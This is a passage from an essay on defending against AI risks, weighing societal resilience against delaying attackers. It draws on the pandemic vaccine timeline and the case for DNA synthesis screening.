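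In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think its effects will come more slowly, because people and organizations take time to change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor had favored defenses outside the model because the model often lacks the context needed to detect misuse. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords, but the recipient's email system can check the sender and the link.

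Resilience also helps against dangers that don't involve AI. Gronvall considers DNA screening necessary but only one measure among many, and wants more money for vaccine development and hospital readiness, which would also help in a natural pandemic. AI could help with some of this work. *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that AI's potential to expand the solutions deserves at least as much attention as the threats.

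But some defenses are too slow to prevent enormous harm. Regulators authorized the first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine almost 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, and many poor countries waited much longer for doses. Several governments have since adopted a goal of 100 days. Even that could be too long. If 100 people were infected when doctors noticed an outbreak, and the number doubled every week, about 1.6 million would be infected after 14 weeks. Distancing and masks would slow the spread but would greatly disrupt everyone's life and work. Better ventilation and stocks of protective equipment work against many germs and can be ready in advance. Governments may neglect this kind of resilience because they would have to pay for it in thousands of buildings without knowing whether an attack will ever come.

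The balance between the two approaches should therefore depend on the harm. Against most criminal hacking, resilience is the better investment, because criminals already have capable models on their computers and the basic defenses are well known. Against an engineered pandemic, even a modest delay to an attacker is valuable, because the defenses take so long to build. IFP wants to delay attackers, starting with DNA screening, to allow time for better defenses. By its count, fewer than 50 people worldwide work full-time on DNA synthesis security, so even a small government program could add substantially to the effort.
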